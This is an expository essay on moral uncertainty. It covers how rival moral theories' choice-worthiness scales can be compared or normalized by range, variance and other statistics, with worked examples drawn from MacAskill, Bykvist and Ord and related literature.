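# Putting rival moral theories on a common scale: variance, range and other statistical normalizations under moral uncertainty

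## Why the choice of unit decides the answer

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, not about ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who can spend £20 on dinner out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. A government weighing a carbon tax is in the same position if its members do not know how much the interests of future people matter compared with those of people alive now.

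Catholic theologians argued over a version of the question in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, sustained modern interest dates from Ted Lockhart's 2000 book. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that a person's moral doubts do not affect what she ought to do. If they are right, the problem of units does not arise. Many others find that hard to believe, since people have to act on the moral beliefs they have.

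The simplest policy is to follow the theory in which one has the most credence, or degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which this looks reckless. Susan, a doctor, must choose among three treatments and thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Treatment A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. Treatment C is the reverse. Treatment B is slightly wrong either way. B looks like the sensible choice even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, because A and C each have a 50% chance of being extremely wrong.

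A rule that delivers this verdict needs amounts as well as probabilities. These are amounts of choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to one theory. Most of the literature starts from the rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, or MEC. Under MEC, one multiplies each option's choice-worthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest sum.

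$$EC(A)=\sum_i p_i\,CW_i(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choice-worthiness of option A on that theory. This is the ordinary expected-value rule with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues rest their main argument for the rule on this similarity. They argue that decision theorists use the same rule for uncertainty about biology and other subjects, and about both necessary and contingent truths, so it would be arbitrary to switch rules only for moral propositions.

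The sum, however, adds one theory's number to another's. Whether that addition means anything depends on where the numbers come from.

### How a ranking becomes a set of numbers

The standard method for measuring how far apart options are in someone's preferences uses lotteries. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would work equally well, and Bangkok would then be at 4. Multiplying the first set of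 numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the second set.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this construction works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes N at least as much as M, and M at least as much as L, she likes N at least as much as L.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in her ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
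- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was.

A moral theory that orders all options, including lotteries, and satisfies the axioms yields a choice-worthiness function in the same way. The function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if $CW$ represents the theory, so does $k\,CW+c$ for any positive $k$ and any $c$.

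A scale of this sort is an interval scale. Its zero and unit are conventions, but the ratios between differences stay the same whichever conventions are used. On either set of numbers, Cardiff beats Bangkok by a third of the margin by which Bangkok beats Amsterdam. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as warm" is meaningless, but two rises that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit.

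The construction doesn't show how much is at stake for one person compared with another, and MEC needs that comparison between moral theories. Two people might rank all three cities, and every lottery over them, the same way, even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their utility functions would be identical. Two moral theories could likewise have identical utility functions but differ in how much is at stake.

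The lottery method measures how a theory ranks gambles, which need not match the strength of reasons one for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making points out that a total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of everyone's welfare, could consistently be cautious about risk, so that doubling total welfare less than doubles the utility. Many moral views also lack an interval scale. Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, without claiming that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. The problem of units concerns theories that have interval scales.

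### The shift cancels and the factor stays

Suppose someone rewrites every theory's numbers in a different but equally legitimate way, replacing $CW_i$ by $k_i\,CW_i+c_i$. The difference in expected choice-worthiness between two options A and B then becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\,k_i\,\bigl[CW_i(A)-CW_i(B)\bigr].$$

The constants $c_i$ cancel because each raises A and B by the same amount. MEC only compares options with one another, so the location of a theory's zero makes no difference.

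Each factor $k_i$ still multiplies a credence, so doubling all of a theory's numbers has the same effect on the decision as doubling the credence in that theory relative to the credence in the others. Someone could carefully work out how plausible she finds each theory, accept whatever units the theories come with, and end up acting as though her credences were quite different.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three options and two theories, T1 and T2, where the decision-maker has credence one half in each theory. The table shows the sums with the original numbers and after dividing T2's numbers by 10. This division makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on both theories.

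| Option | T1 | T2 | Expected value, as written | T2 divided by 10 | Expected value, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | **49.5** | 9 | **9** |
| C | 0 | 100 | **50** | 10 | 5 |

C wins narrowly with the numbers as written, but B wins by a wide margin when both theories have equal ranges. T2 is the same theory in both calculations, because its numbers represent only that B lies nine tenths of the way from A to C. Using the original numbers to compare the theories means accepting that the step from B to C on T2 is ten times as large as the step from A to B on T1, and nobody has given a reason to believe that.

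Every option, including A, is the right answer under some choice of unit, even with the theories and credences held fixed. If we leave T1's numbers unchanged and multiply T2's original numbers by a factor $k$, C wins when $k$ is above 0.9, B wins when it is between 1/90 and 0.9, and A wins when it is below 1/90. The original numbers correspond to $k=1$, which is close to the border between B and C, and equalizing the ranges corresponds to $k=0.1$.

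One alternative is the Borda rule, a voting method that ignores the numbers and scores each option by how many others it beats. Here it produces a three-way tie, which also seems wrong. B is nearly as good as the best option on both theories, while A and C are each the worst option on one of them, and a rule that uses only rankings can't take into account how close B is to the best. With equal ranges, B wins at any credence in T1 between 10% and 90%. The example shows that some convention is needed and that the choice matters, but it doesn't establish that equal ranges are the correct convention. Lockhart proposed that convention, and it has serious rivals.

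The effect can be far larger with real theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, consider total utilitarianism alongside average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong on the average view, and failing to do it is wrong on the total view. The question is which wrong is greater.

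One seemingly harmless way to set the units is to let total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds that contain a single person, where total and average wellbeing are the same number. In a world of eight billion people with average wellbeing $w$, quadrupling the population while halving the average raises the total by eight billion times $w$ and lowers the average by $w/2$, so the stakes on the total view are 16 billion times the stakes on the average view. Someone 99.9% confident in average utilitarianism would still have to act as a total utilitarian. If the theories instead agree about worlds of $10^{100}$ people, the stakes on the average view are roughly $6\times10^{89}$ times those on the total view, and she would have to follow the average view at almost any credence. Her credences have almost no influence on the outcome in either case.

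### What a common scale could be for

Economists faced this problem long before moral philosophers did, when they tried to compare utility between people. Alice's preferences may determine how much she prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, and Bob's may do the same for beer and vodka, but nothing in either person's preferences makes Alice's gap twice the size of Bob's. Anyone who wants to add up people's utilities has to choose a unit for each person. One old proposal, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to their best. This is the equal-ranges calculation from the table, applied to people instead of theories.

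The zero-one rule is an example of statistical normalization, which means choosing the factors $k_i$ so that some statistic of the values, such as the range or the variance, is the same for every person or every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone who normalizes this way might be making. The distinction matters because an objection can defeat one claim without affecting another.

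The most ambitious claim for a normalization is that it matches how the theories really compare. For persons, this would mean that each person's best outcome is as good for them as anyone else's best outcome is for that other person, and likewise for the worst. The same kind of claim about moral theories is mistaken if the true comparison, supposing there is one, is different.

Someone could also accept that there is a true comparison between theories but argue that decisions should not follow it, because it gives some theories too much influence. A similar problem arises with a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so much stronger than everyone else's that adding up utilities would always favor them. Someone who thinks this unfair might scale down the monster's utilities before adding them, without denying how strong the preferences are. The equivalent among theories might be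 a near-absolutist view on which nobody may tell a lie unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. Suppose a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives this view the remaining one in a million, and suppose both theories put the same value on saving a life. The expected loss from a lie is then on the order of $10^{94}$ lives, so she may not lie even to save billions. On this account, normalization adjusts the true comparison for use in decisions.

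The third possible claim, a much more modest one, is that the theories have no common unit, but a decision has to be made anyway and the normalization supplies a scale for making it. Range voting uses a scale in this way. Each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Nobody has to believe that one voter's 10 measures the same strength of feeling as another's. MacAskill and colleagues interpret Lockhart's proposal this way because he wrote that the extremes of different theories "should be considered equal", not that they are equal, though they admit that his text is ambiguous. Whether theories ever share a unit should be settled before any normalizing starts.

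If the theories do not determine the unit, we need some other reason to choose one statistic over another. The usual candidate is the principle of equal say, which says that theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence on her decisions. Equal influence is vague until someone specifies how to measure it, and philosophers dispute whether fairness between theories, as opposed to fairness between people, makes sense at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They agree that it bears on the two less ambitious uses, which are correcting a comparison that gives some theories too much power and supplying a scale where there is none.

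## First check whether the theories already share a unit

Normalizing two theories replaces any existing comparison between them, so anyone planning to normalize should first check for one. A comparison is sometimes easy to find because the theories disagree about only one question. For example, if the philosopher Peter Singer is right about what the rich owe the poor, the duty to give to development charities is much stronger than if he is wrong. People understand this claim without a theory of units because the two views differ only on the duty to give.

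### Theories that differ only in who counts

MacAskill and colleagues compare two versions of utilitarianism that define welfare the same way and aim to maximize its total. One counts only humans, while the other counts all sentient creatures and treats an animal life as worth half a human life. Suppose only three outcomes are possible. The last column shows the effect of range normalization, the equal-ranges calculation from the previous section.

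| Outcome | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The original numbers match in the second row, as expected for theories that disagree only about animals. After range normalization, a hundred humans are worth 100 on the humans-only theory but 20 on the all-sentient-creatures theory. Equalizing the variance instead raises the 20 only to about 22 if the three outcomes have equal weight, because the standard deviation is about 4.6 times as large on the all-sentient-creatures theory as on the humans-only theory.

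The mismatch changes decisions. For someone with credence one half in each theory, a human life has an expected value of 1 on the original numbers and an animal life 0.25, so four animals balance one human. After range normalization the values are 0.6 and 0.05, so it takes twelve animals. If the third outcome contained 8,000 animals instead of 800, it would take 84. Each animal would count for less because more animals were possible, which neither theory implies.

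MacAskill and colleagues call an account of intertheoretic comparison structural if it uses only the shape of each theory's choice-worthiness function, such as its range or variance, and ignores which options are which. The animal case is one of their five arguments against such accounts. All five rely on the same reasoning, that a structural account permits exactly one comparison between any two theories and so fails if a person could reasonably believe in a different comparison.

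### Beliefs that a statistic rules out

Meursault, in another of the five cases, starts with common-sense morality and becomes a nihilist through his reading. He decides that art has no value in itself, then that he has no reason to care about other people, and finally that even his own happiness is neutral. Intuitively, he thought less was at stake after each step. On a structural account, the stakes stay constant until the last step and then drop to nothing, so when he gives up on art, whatever he still values has to become more important to make up the difference. A theory on which only his own comfort matters would get the same range as common-sense morality. A defender of normalization could answer that any theory that ranks options deserves an equal vote. That may be a good rule for making decisions, but it gives Meursault no reason to think he has misdescribed his own beliefs.

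Abel is unsure whether pleasure, artistic and scientific achievement, or both matter. He is sure how to weigh them if both matter, and he uses that weighting to compare the theory that values only pleasure with the theory that values only achievement.

| Option | Pleasure only | Achievement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: much pleasure, little achievement | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B: much achievement, little pleasure | 0 | 200 | 200 |
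| C: some of each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Range normalization halves the middle column and turns the last one into 0, 100 and 50. Suppose Abel's credences are 55% in pleasure only, 35% in achievement only and 10% in both. B beats A by 90 to 65 on his own numbers, but A beats B by 55 to 45 once the ranges are equal. The second result contradicts the one thing he was sure of, which is how pleasure and achievement compare. He can fairly ask why the spread of values over three options should change his mind about that. However, the comparison depends entirely on his 10% credence in the mixed theory, and if he ruled that theory out he would seem to have no exchange rate left.

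Beth has the same doubts as Abel, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered. She therefore takes the pleasure-only and achievement-only theories to be incomparable too. A structural account still gives her an exact exchange rate between them. A defender could restrict the account to comparable theories, but identifying those would require looking at what the theories value, and the account was attractive because it avoided that. Beth still has to choose, and she could use a normalization as a voting rule, provided that nobody presents the result as the true exchange rate.

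In the last case, Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships give the welfare of her family and friends extra value. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally, which could happen in two ways. Under what MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought. Under kinship utilitarianism, she has a morally important relationship to every human being, so strangers matter more than she thought. The two views rank all options and lotteries identically, but if her family used to count ten times as much as strangers, every difference in value is ten times as large under the kinship view. MacAskill and colleagues call a theory that multiplies another's differences in this way an amplified version of it. A structural account cannot distinguish a theory from an amplified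 version of it, because it always gives two theories with the same interval scale the same normalized numbers.

The most disputed premise in the five arguments is that Sophie's two views differ in size. MacAskill and colleagues list several signs that they do. Killing someone is wrong for one reason on the Benthamite view and for two on the kinship view. Disappointment would be a fitting response to the Benthamite view, and a sense of connection with strangers would be a fitting response to the kinship view. And if Sophie has 80% credence in a non-consequentialist theory, under MEC she acts as a utilitarian more often when the other 20% is in the kinship view than when it is in the Benthamite view. A skeptic about units will not accept the point about MEC as evidence, since it assumes that the theories are comparable. The point about reasons is better, though having two reasons instead of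 one does not determine how much worse the act is. The animal case and Abel's case require only that two theories can have a part in common.

All five arguments are against the claim that a statistic reveals how theories really compare. Someone can accept them all and still normalize because no comparison is available, or because a high-stakes theory would otherwise have too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues themselves recommend equalizing variance when theories are incomparable.

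### Utilitarianism and prioritarianism

Two theories can be very similar and still lack an obvious shared unit. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, closely resembles utilitarianism, but the prioritarian ranking fits two descriptions of how they differ. Prioritarians may care as much as utilitarians about the well-off and more about the badly off, or they may care as much about the badly off and less about the well-off.

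The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for agreement between theories. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree about the ratio between some differences in choice-worthiness, we may assume that they also agree about the size of those differences. As a test case, a drug would give two women, Annie and Betty, nine more years of life each. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both is exactly twice as good as saving one, so saving one more life looks like a candidate unit.

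Suppose that the value of a life is the number of years lived for the utilitarian, and the square root of that number for the prioritarian. If Annie and Betty are 16, the drug raises the utilitarian value of each life by $25-16=9$ and the prioritarian value by $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$. One prioritarian unit then equals 9 utilitarian units. For a person of age $a$ the exchange rate is

$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{a+9}-\sqrt{a}}=\sqrt{a+9}+\sqrt{a}.$$

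The rate is 3 for a newborn, 9 at age 16 and about 16.5 at age 64. MacAskill and colleagues give about 18 for the last figure because they round the square-root difference to 0.5. The rate depends on whose lives we use to set it, so "one more life" is not a unit the theories share. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal because of this inconsistency. Matching total and average utilitarianism on worlds of a fixed size fails in the same way, since each size gives a different rate.

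### The skeptics

Some philosophers think different moral theories never share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues place Hudson, Gracely, and Gustafsson and Torpman in this group, and perhaps Brian Hedden. John Broome thinks theories almost never share one. The simplest argument for skepticism starts with similar theories, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. If even these two have no common unit, it seems that theories as different as utilitarianism and virtue ethics can't have one either.

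Other cases, however, suggest that moral theories can be compared. The two views about animals seem easy to compare, and so do different people's opinions, as when we say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. A skeptic might read this as a claim about rank, that the act is at the 40th percentile of James's ordering and the 20th of Jane's. But ranks don't explain how people reason when they are unsure. Someone who thinks eating factory-farmed chicken is probably fine may still avoid it because it would be so much worse if animals had rights, which compares a difference on one view with a difference on another.

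Hedden starts from the absurd decisions that a comparison can produce, as when a common unit for total and average utilitarianism leaves a person's credences with almost no influence. He adds that no choice of unit avoids this problem, because for any given fall in average happiness, the average view far outweighs the total view when the population increase is small and is far outweighed by it when the increase is large.

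MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this kind of argument about an empirical hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. That possibility would have dominated any decision about the test until physicists had done the calculations, but it would have been silly to conclude from this that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed. The reply works when we have an independent reason to believe the comparison between two theories. A utilitarian who wonders whether future people count as well as present ones has such a reason. Total utilitarianism may then dominate her decisions, since billions of people are alive now and trillions may live later. But Teller's example doesn't show that we have such a reason when we compare total and average utilitarianism.

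Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that units can't be compared between any two moral theories, because each theory's unit is arbitrary. If a moral theory is only an ordering of options and lotteries, no fact could make a unit on one theory larger than a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would make even the two views about animals incomparable. They reject the premise, arguing that a theory also includes an account of why acts are right or wrong, and that theories with the same ordering can differ in that account. Much of the dispute over comparison is about whether these accounts can differ in magnitude as well as in content.

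### Comparing theories through what they share

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), tries to show only that some comparisons are possible. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty has it too. She has credence $p$ in a theory on which only pleasure counts and $1-p$ in a theory on which both do. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the mixed theory an aestheton. The expected value of an option $O$ is then

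$$EV(O)=\text{hedons}(O)+(1-p)\,\text{aesthetons}(O).$$

Pleasure gets full weight because both theories value it equally, and beauty is discounted by the chance that it has no value. If $p$ is 0.6, an option with 10 hedons beats one with 4 hedons and 12 aesthetons by 10 to 8.8, and the calculation uses no statistic of either theory.

We can compare two theories through a good they both value only if they value it on the same grounds. Suppose Clara accepts the pleasure-only theory on the assumption that value is an objective feature of certain experiences, and the mixed theory on the assumption that morality is only the pursuit of things people happen to care about. Both theories would value pleasure, but Tarsney sees no reason to think they would value it to the same degree.

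Theories can also share a rule for handling uncertainty instead of a quantity. For example, David believes in absolute prohibitions and thinks one applies whenever his act would more likely than not violate it. He could save ten people by killing Thomas, who might be a malicious attacker or an innocent person who poses a threat unintentionally. David is also unsure whether killing an innocent threat is wrong. If he thinks it 70% likely that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% likely that killing innocent threats is wrong, the chance of violating a prohibition is 42%, so his rule permits killing Thomas. This combines his factual and moral uncertainty without a scale of choice-worthiness.

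In a harder case, Simone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, on which the welfare of people below some threshold counts twice as much as that of people above it. If the extra weight comes from a further value such as fairness, both theories give the same weight to people above the threshold. If it comes from a limit on what better-off people can demand of others, both theories give the same weight to people below it. If the extra weight is a brute fact, Tarsney thinks the comparison is still roughly fixed, and that welfare below the threshold should count between one and two times as much on the sufficientarian theory as on the utilitarian theory.

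Such bounds can settle most of her decisions. Let $r$ be that multiple, and give each theory a credence of one half. A unit of welfare below the threshold then outweighs a unit above it by a factor of

$$\frac{1+r}{1+r/2},$$

which runs from 1.33 when $r=1$ to 1.5 when $r=2$. Simone should reject a policy that gives better-off people 1.2 units for every unit it takes from the badly off, and accept one that gives them 1.6. She needs a more exact unit only if the figure lies between 1.33 and 1.5. Without any bounds on $r$, the uncertain region would stretch from 1 to 2.

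MacAskill and colleagues object that comparing theories through shared goods can produce contradictory exchange rates. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty, and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. Combining these rates implies that a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney requires either that the rates be consistent or that she have some belief explaining why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this begs the question, since the skeptic denies that she needs any belief about how the theories compare. The shared-goods account may well be inadequate as a complete explanation of comparison, but it still provides a good practical check, because a contradiction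 in the rates means that at least one assumed match was wrong.

Tarsney grants that groups of comparable theories may be small and rare, but he thinks even a few are enough to answer skeptics who reject weighing moral doubts. Duties to one's country and to one's family might be incomparable within a single moral theory, yet nobody concludes from this that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns. An agent could weigh theories within each comparable group and use some other rule between groups, such as acting on her best guess. Weighing within groups would also reduce a problem with following the most likely theory. Someone who spreads her credence over many slightly different versions of consequentialism might otherwise have to act on a rival theory that she considers very unlikely.

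### Comparisons that do not depend on shared parts

MacAskill and colleagues defend a more ambitious view, on which all theories place options on one underlying scale of choice-worthiness. They compare choice-worthiness to mass. Many people find it intelligible that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, with the ratios between objects' masses unchanged. Philosophers who accept this possibility take mass to be a property of the object itself, which explains relations such as "heavier than". If choice-worthiness works the same way, a theory and its amplified version are different theories, just as the two universes are different.

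In their chapter on variance, MacAskill and colleagues offer utilitarianism and prioritarianism as a plausible case of incomparable theories. On the underlying-scale view, there are instead infinitely many prioritarian theories, which differ in how large they make the stakes, and an agent should divide her credence among them. She should give very little to a version on which an extra healthy year for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth to a utilitarian. With a full set of credences, she could apply MEC directly, without normalization, but those credences are hard to arrive at. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. These can rule out absurd factors like a million but may not settle whether the factor should be one or three.

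Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, explains comparisons between theories without the underlying scale. On his account, they result from ideal deliberation, guided by norms for belief, about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty, so they do not hold independently of uncertain agents. He presents this as the simpler picture of what exists. An earlier proposal by Ross, which MacAskill and colleagues say Riedener has also endorsed, likewise starts from what an uncertain agent should do. Suppose Kate has 20% credence in Singer's view of our duties to the poor and 80% in a common-sense view on which she may keep her money. If she should give the money away, the stakes must be at least four times as large on Singer's view as on the common-sense view.

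MacAskill and colleagues think this reverses the order of explanation. On their account, we judge that Kate should give because we already see that more is at stake on Singer's view. A constructivist would accept the reversal and say that the comparison consists only in good deliberation. Someone trying to decide still has a practical problem, because she needs norms definite enough to yield a number before she knows what to do.

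Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid the problem by leaving theories out. As Carr explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2022), the agent has credences about the genuine degree of choice-worthiness of each option, whatever the true theory turns out to be, and maximizes

$$\sum_{\lambda} cr\bigl(u(a)=\lambda\bigr)\,\lambda.$$

Here $cr(u(a)=\lambda)$ is her credence that option $a$ has choice-worthiness $\lambda$. In the table about animals, she might be 50% confident that the outcome with 800 animals is worth 100 and 50% confident that it is worth 500, which gives an expected value of 300. She never has to compare the theories themselves. But 100 and 500 are on the same scale only because a human life is worth 1 in both cases, and if the theories share no such unit, she still has to justify her numbers.

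Ron Aboodi (2022) raises this problem in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, a reply to Carr. His example is whether the suffering of fish is as intrinsically bad as human suffering. He argues that Carr's method doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons, because that need was never specific to theories. He still thinks people can use the method.

### When to normalize

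These disputes are unlikely to end soon, but a person can make a decision without resolving most of them. She can work through four checks, and should normalize only if the decision is still open after them.

1. Look for something that both theories value to the same degree and for the same reasons, or a third theory that links them as Abel's mixed theory does. A useful question is whether moving from one theory to the other would change her opinion of that thing. If it would not, it can serve as the unit. If the theories share a rule for uncertainty instead, as David's do, she can apply the rule directly.
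2. Try the proposed unit on a different case. Saving a life at 16 and saving one at 64 gave different rates for the prioritarian, so that unit fails. Where several theories are involved, follow the exchange rates around any loop and see whether they return to their starting value.
3. If no exact unit survives, set the widest bounds on the exchange rate that she can defend and calculate the result at both ends. When one option has the highest expected value at both ends it also has it everywhere in between, because the expected values change linearly with the rate.
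4. If the winner changes within the bounds, find the rate at which it changes and ask whether there is any reason to think the true rate lies on one side of it. In the three-option example from the previous section, C beat B only when the factor on T2 was above 0.9, so someone with good reason to put it below 0.5 could stop there.

Normalization is for cases where a decision-maker can't defend any bounds on how the theories compare, or where the bounds she can defend don't settle the decision. If she has found a shared unit but normalizes anyway to keep one theory from dominating, she is overriding a comparison she believes in and needs an argument from fairness to justify it. If only some of her theories share a unit, those should keep their common scale when she normalizes them against the rest.

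## Choosing the statistic: range, variance and their rivals

Two theories can have equal spread by one measure and very different spread by another, so a decision-maker who normalizes them must still choose which statistic to equalize.

Lockhart chose the range. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories tells a decision-maker to treat every theory's best option in a decision as equally right, and likewise every theory's worst option. The zero-one rule applies the same idea to people instead of theories, and its origin is unclear. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently based on a conversation, and Luce and Raiffa referred to it in 1957 without citing anyone.

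Lockhart expected critics to say he had concocted the principle just so that theories could be weighed against each other. He answered that it resembles the rule that every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however strongly the voter feels, and that it doesn't "play favorites among moral theories". In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) replied that the principle is still arbitrary, because even if we want to treat theories equally, we could just as well equalize the gap between the mean option and the best one. The economist Amartya Sen had made the same complaint about the zero-one rule in 1970, pointing out that a similarly symmetric rule could assign 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the sum of that person's utilities from all the alternatives.

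Sen and Sepielli offered these alternatives only to show that an appeal to fairness supports several incompatible rules. MacAskill and colleagues accept that Lockhart gave no good reason to prefer the range. They judge the statistics by the principle of equal say, starting with how each treats theories of different shapes.

### Six measures of spread

Suppose a theory assigns the values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ to $n$ options, with mean $m$ and median $M$, and that every option has the same weight. The literature contains six main candidates for the statistic.

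| Statistic | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $\max v-\min v$ | Best minus worst |
| Max-mean | $\max v-m$ | Best minus mean |
| Mean-min | $m-\min v$ | Mean minus worst |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-m)^2$ | Average squared distance from the mean |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert v_i-M\rvert$ | Average distance from the median option |
| Mean absolute difference | $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \lvert v_i-v_j\rvert$ | Average gap between two options drawn at random |

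Max-mean is Sepielli's example and mean-min is Sen's. Sen states his rule using a sum, but with the worst option at 0 that sum is $n(m-\min v)$, so his rule agrees with mean-min as long as everyone is scored over the same number of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced the last three as ways of normalizing theories, and they favor variance.

For five of the statistics, one divides each of the theory's values by the statistic. For variance, one divides by its square root, the standard deviation, because doubling a theory's values quadruples their variance. Subtracting the mean first gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the mean. This subtraction is optional because adding a constant to all of a theory's values doesn't change how MEC ranks the options.

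Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only strength of preference, the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare people's utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this is clearly false because there are alternatives. Their reply seems right, though the alternatives need more information. A theory's range depends only on the values it gives the options being considered, but its mean, median and variance also depend on how much weight each option gets.

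All six statistics are zero for a theory that is indifferent between all options, so its values can't be divided by them. Lockhart counts every option as maximally right in that case, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the theory's numbers as they are. Neither choice affects the decision, because either way the theory adds the same amount to every option's expected value. However, the theory's influence jumps as soon as it departs from indifference. If it values seven options at 5 and the eighth at 5.001, the difference of a thousandth counts for as much under all six rules as if the eighth option were worth a million.

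### How the statistics treat theories of different shapes

MacAskill and colleagues compare the statistics on four shapes of theory, which can be illustrated with eight options. A two-level theory gives four options the value 1 and the other four 0. A view on which all rights violations are equally wrong and everything else is permissible has this shape. An outlier theory gives one option 10, six options 5 and one option 0. Bounded utilitarianism may look like this if most options have similar results and a few are extremely good or bad. The third theory gives seven options 1 and one bad option 0, and the fourth gives seven options 0 and one good option 1.

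For the outlier theory, the mean and the median are both 5. Only the two extreme options differ from 5, so the variance is $(25+25)/8=6.25$ and the standard deviation is 2.5. The best and worst options are 10 apart, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a scaled gap of 4. The average distance from the median is $(5+5)/8=1.25$, and dividing by that instead gives a scaled gap of 8. The average difference between two options drawn at random is about 2.19, which gives a scaled gap of about 4.6. For the two-level theory, every option is half a unit from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the scaled gap is 2. The next table gives the scaled gap between the best and worst options for every combination.

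| Statistic made equal | Two-level | Outlier | One bad option | One good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Variance | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Median deviation | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean difference | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying a whole row by a constant would not change any decision. The first two columns show the main difference between range and variance. When the theories have equal ranges, the step from worst to best counts the same on the two-level theory as on the outlier theory. With equal variances, it counts half as much on the two-level theory, and with equal median deviations, a quarter as much.

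Suppose that someone has credence one half in each of these two theories and has to choose between two options that the theories rank in opposite orders. With equal ranges, the gap between the options is 1 on the two-level theory. On the outlier theory it is 0.5 if one of the options is a middling one, and 1 if they are the two extremes. She therefore follows the two-level theory in every such choice except the one between the extremes, where the theories tie. Yet the outlier theory is indifferent only slightly more often, in 15 of the 28 possible pairs of options, compared with 12 for the two-level theory.

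Equal variance produces a more even result. The two-level theory has a gap of 2, and the outlier theory has a gap of 2 in ordinary disagreements and 4 between its extremes, so the theories usually tie and the outlier theory wins when its extremes are at stake. With the mean absolute difference, the outlier theory's gaps are about 2.3 and 4.6 against 2, so it narrowly wins even ordinary disagreements. With the median deviation, its gaps are 4 and 8, and it wins easily. The exact tie under variance depends on the numbers in the example, but the order of the four statistics reflects how they are calculated. Squaring makes the two extreme options count heavily toward the outlier theory's variance, so dividing by its standard deviation shrinks its gaps more than dividing by an average distance would.

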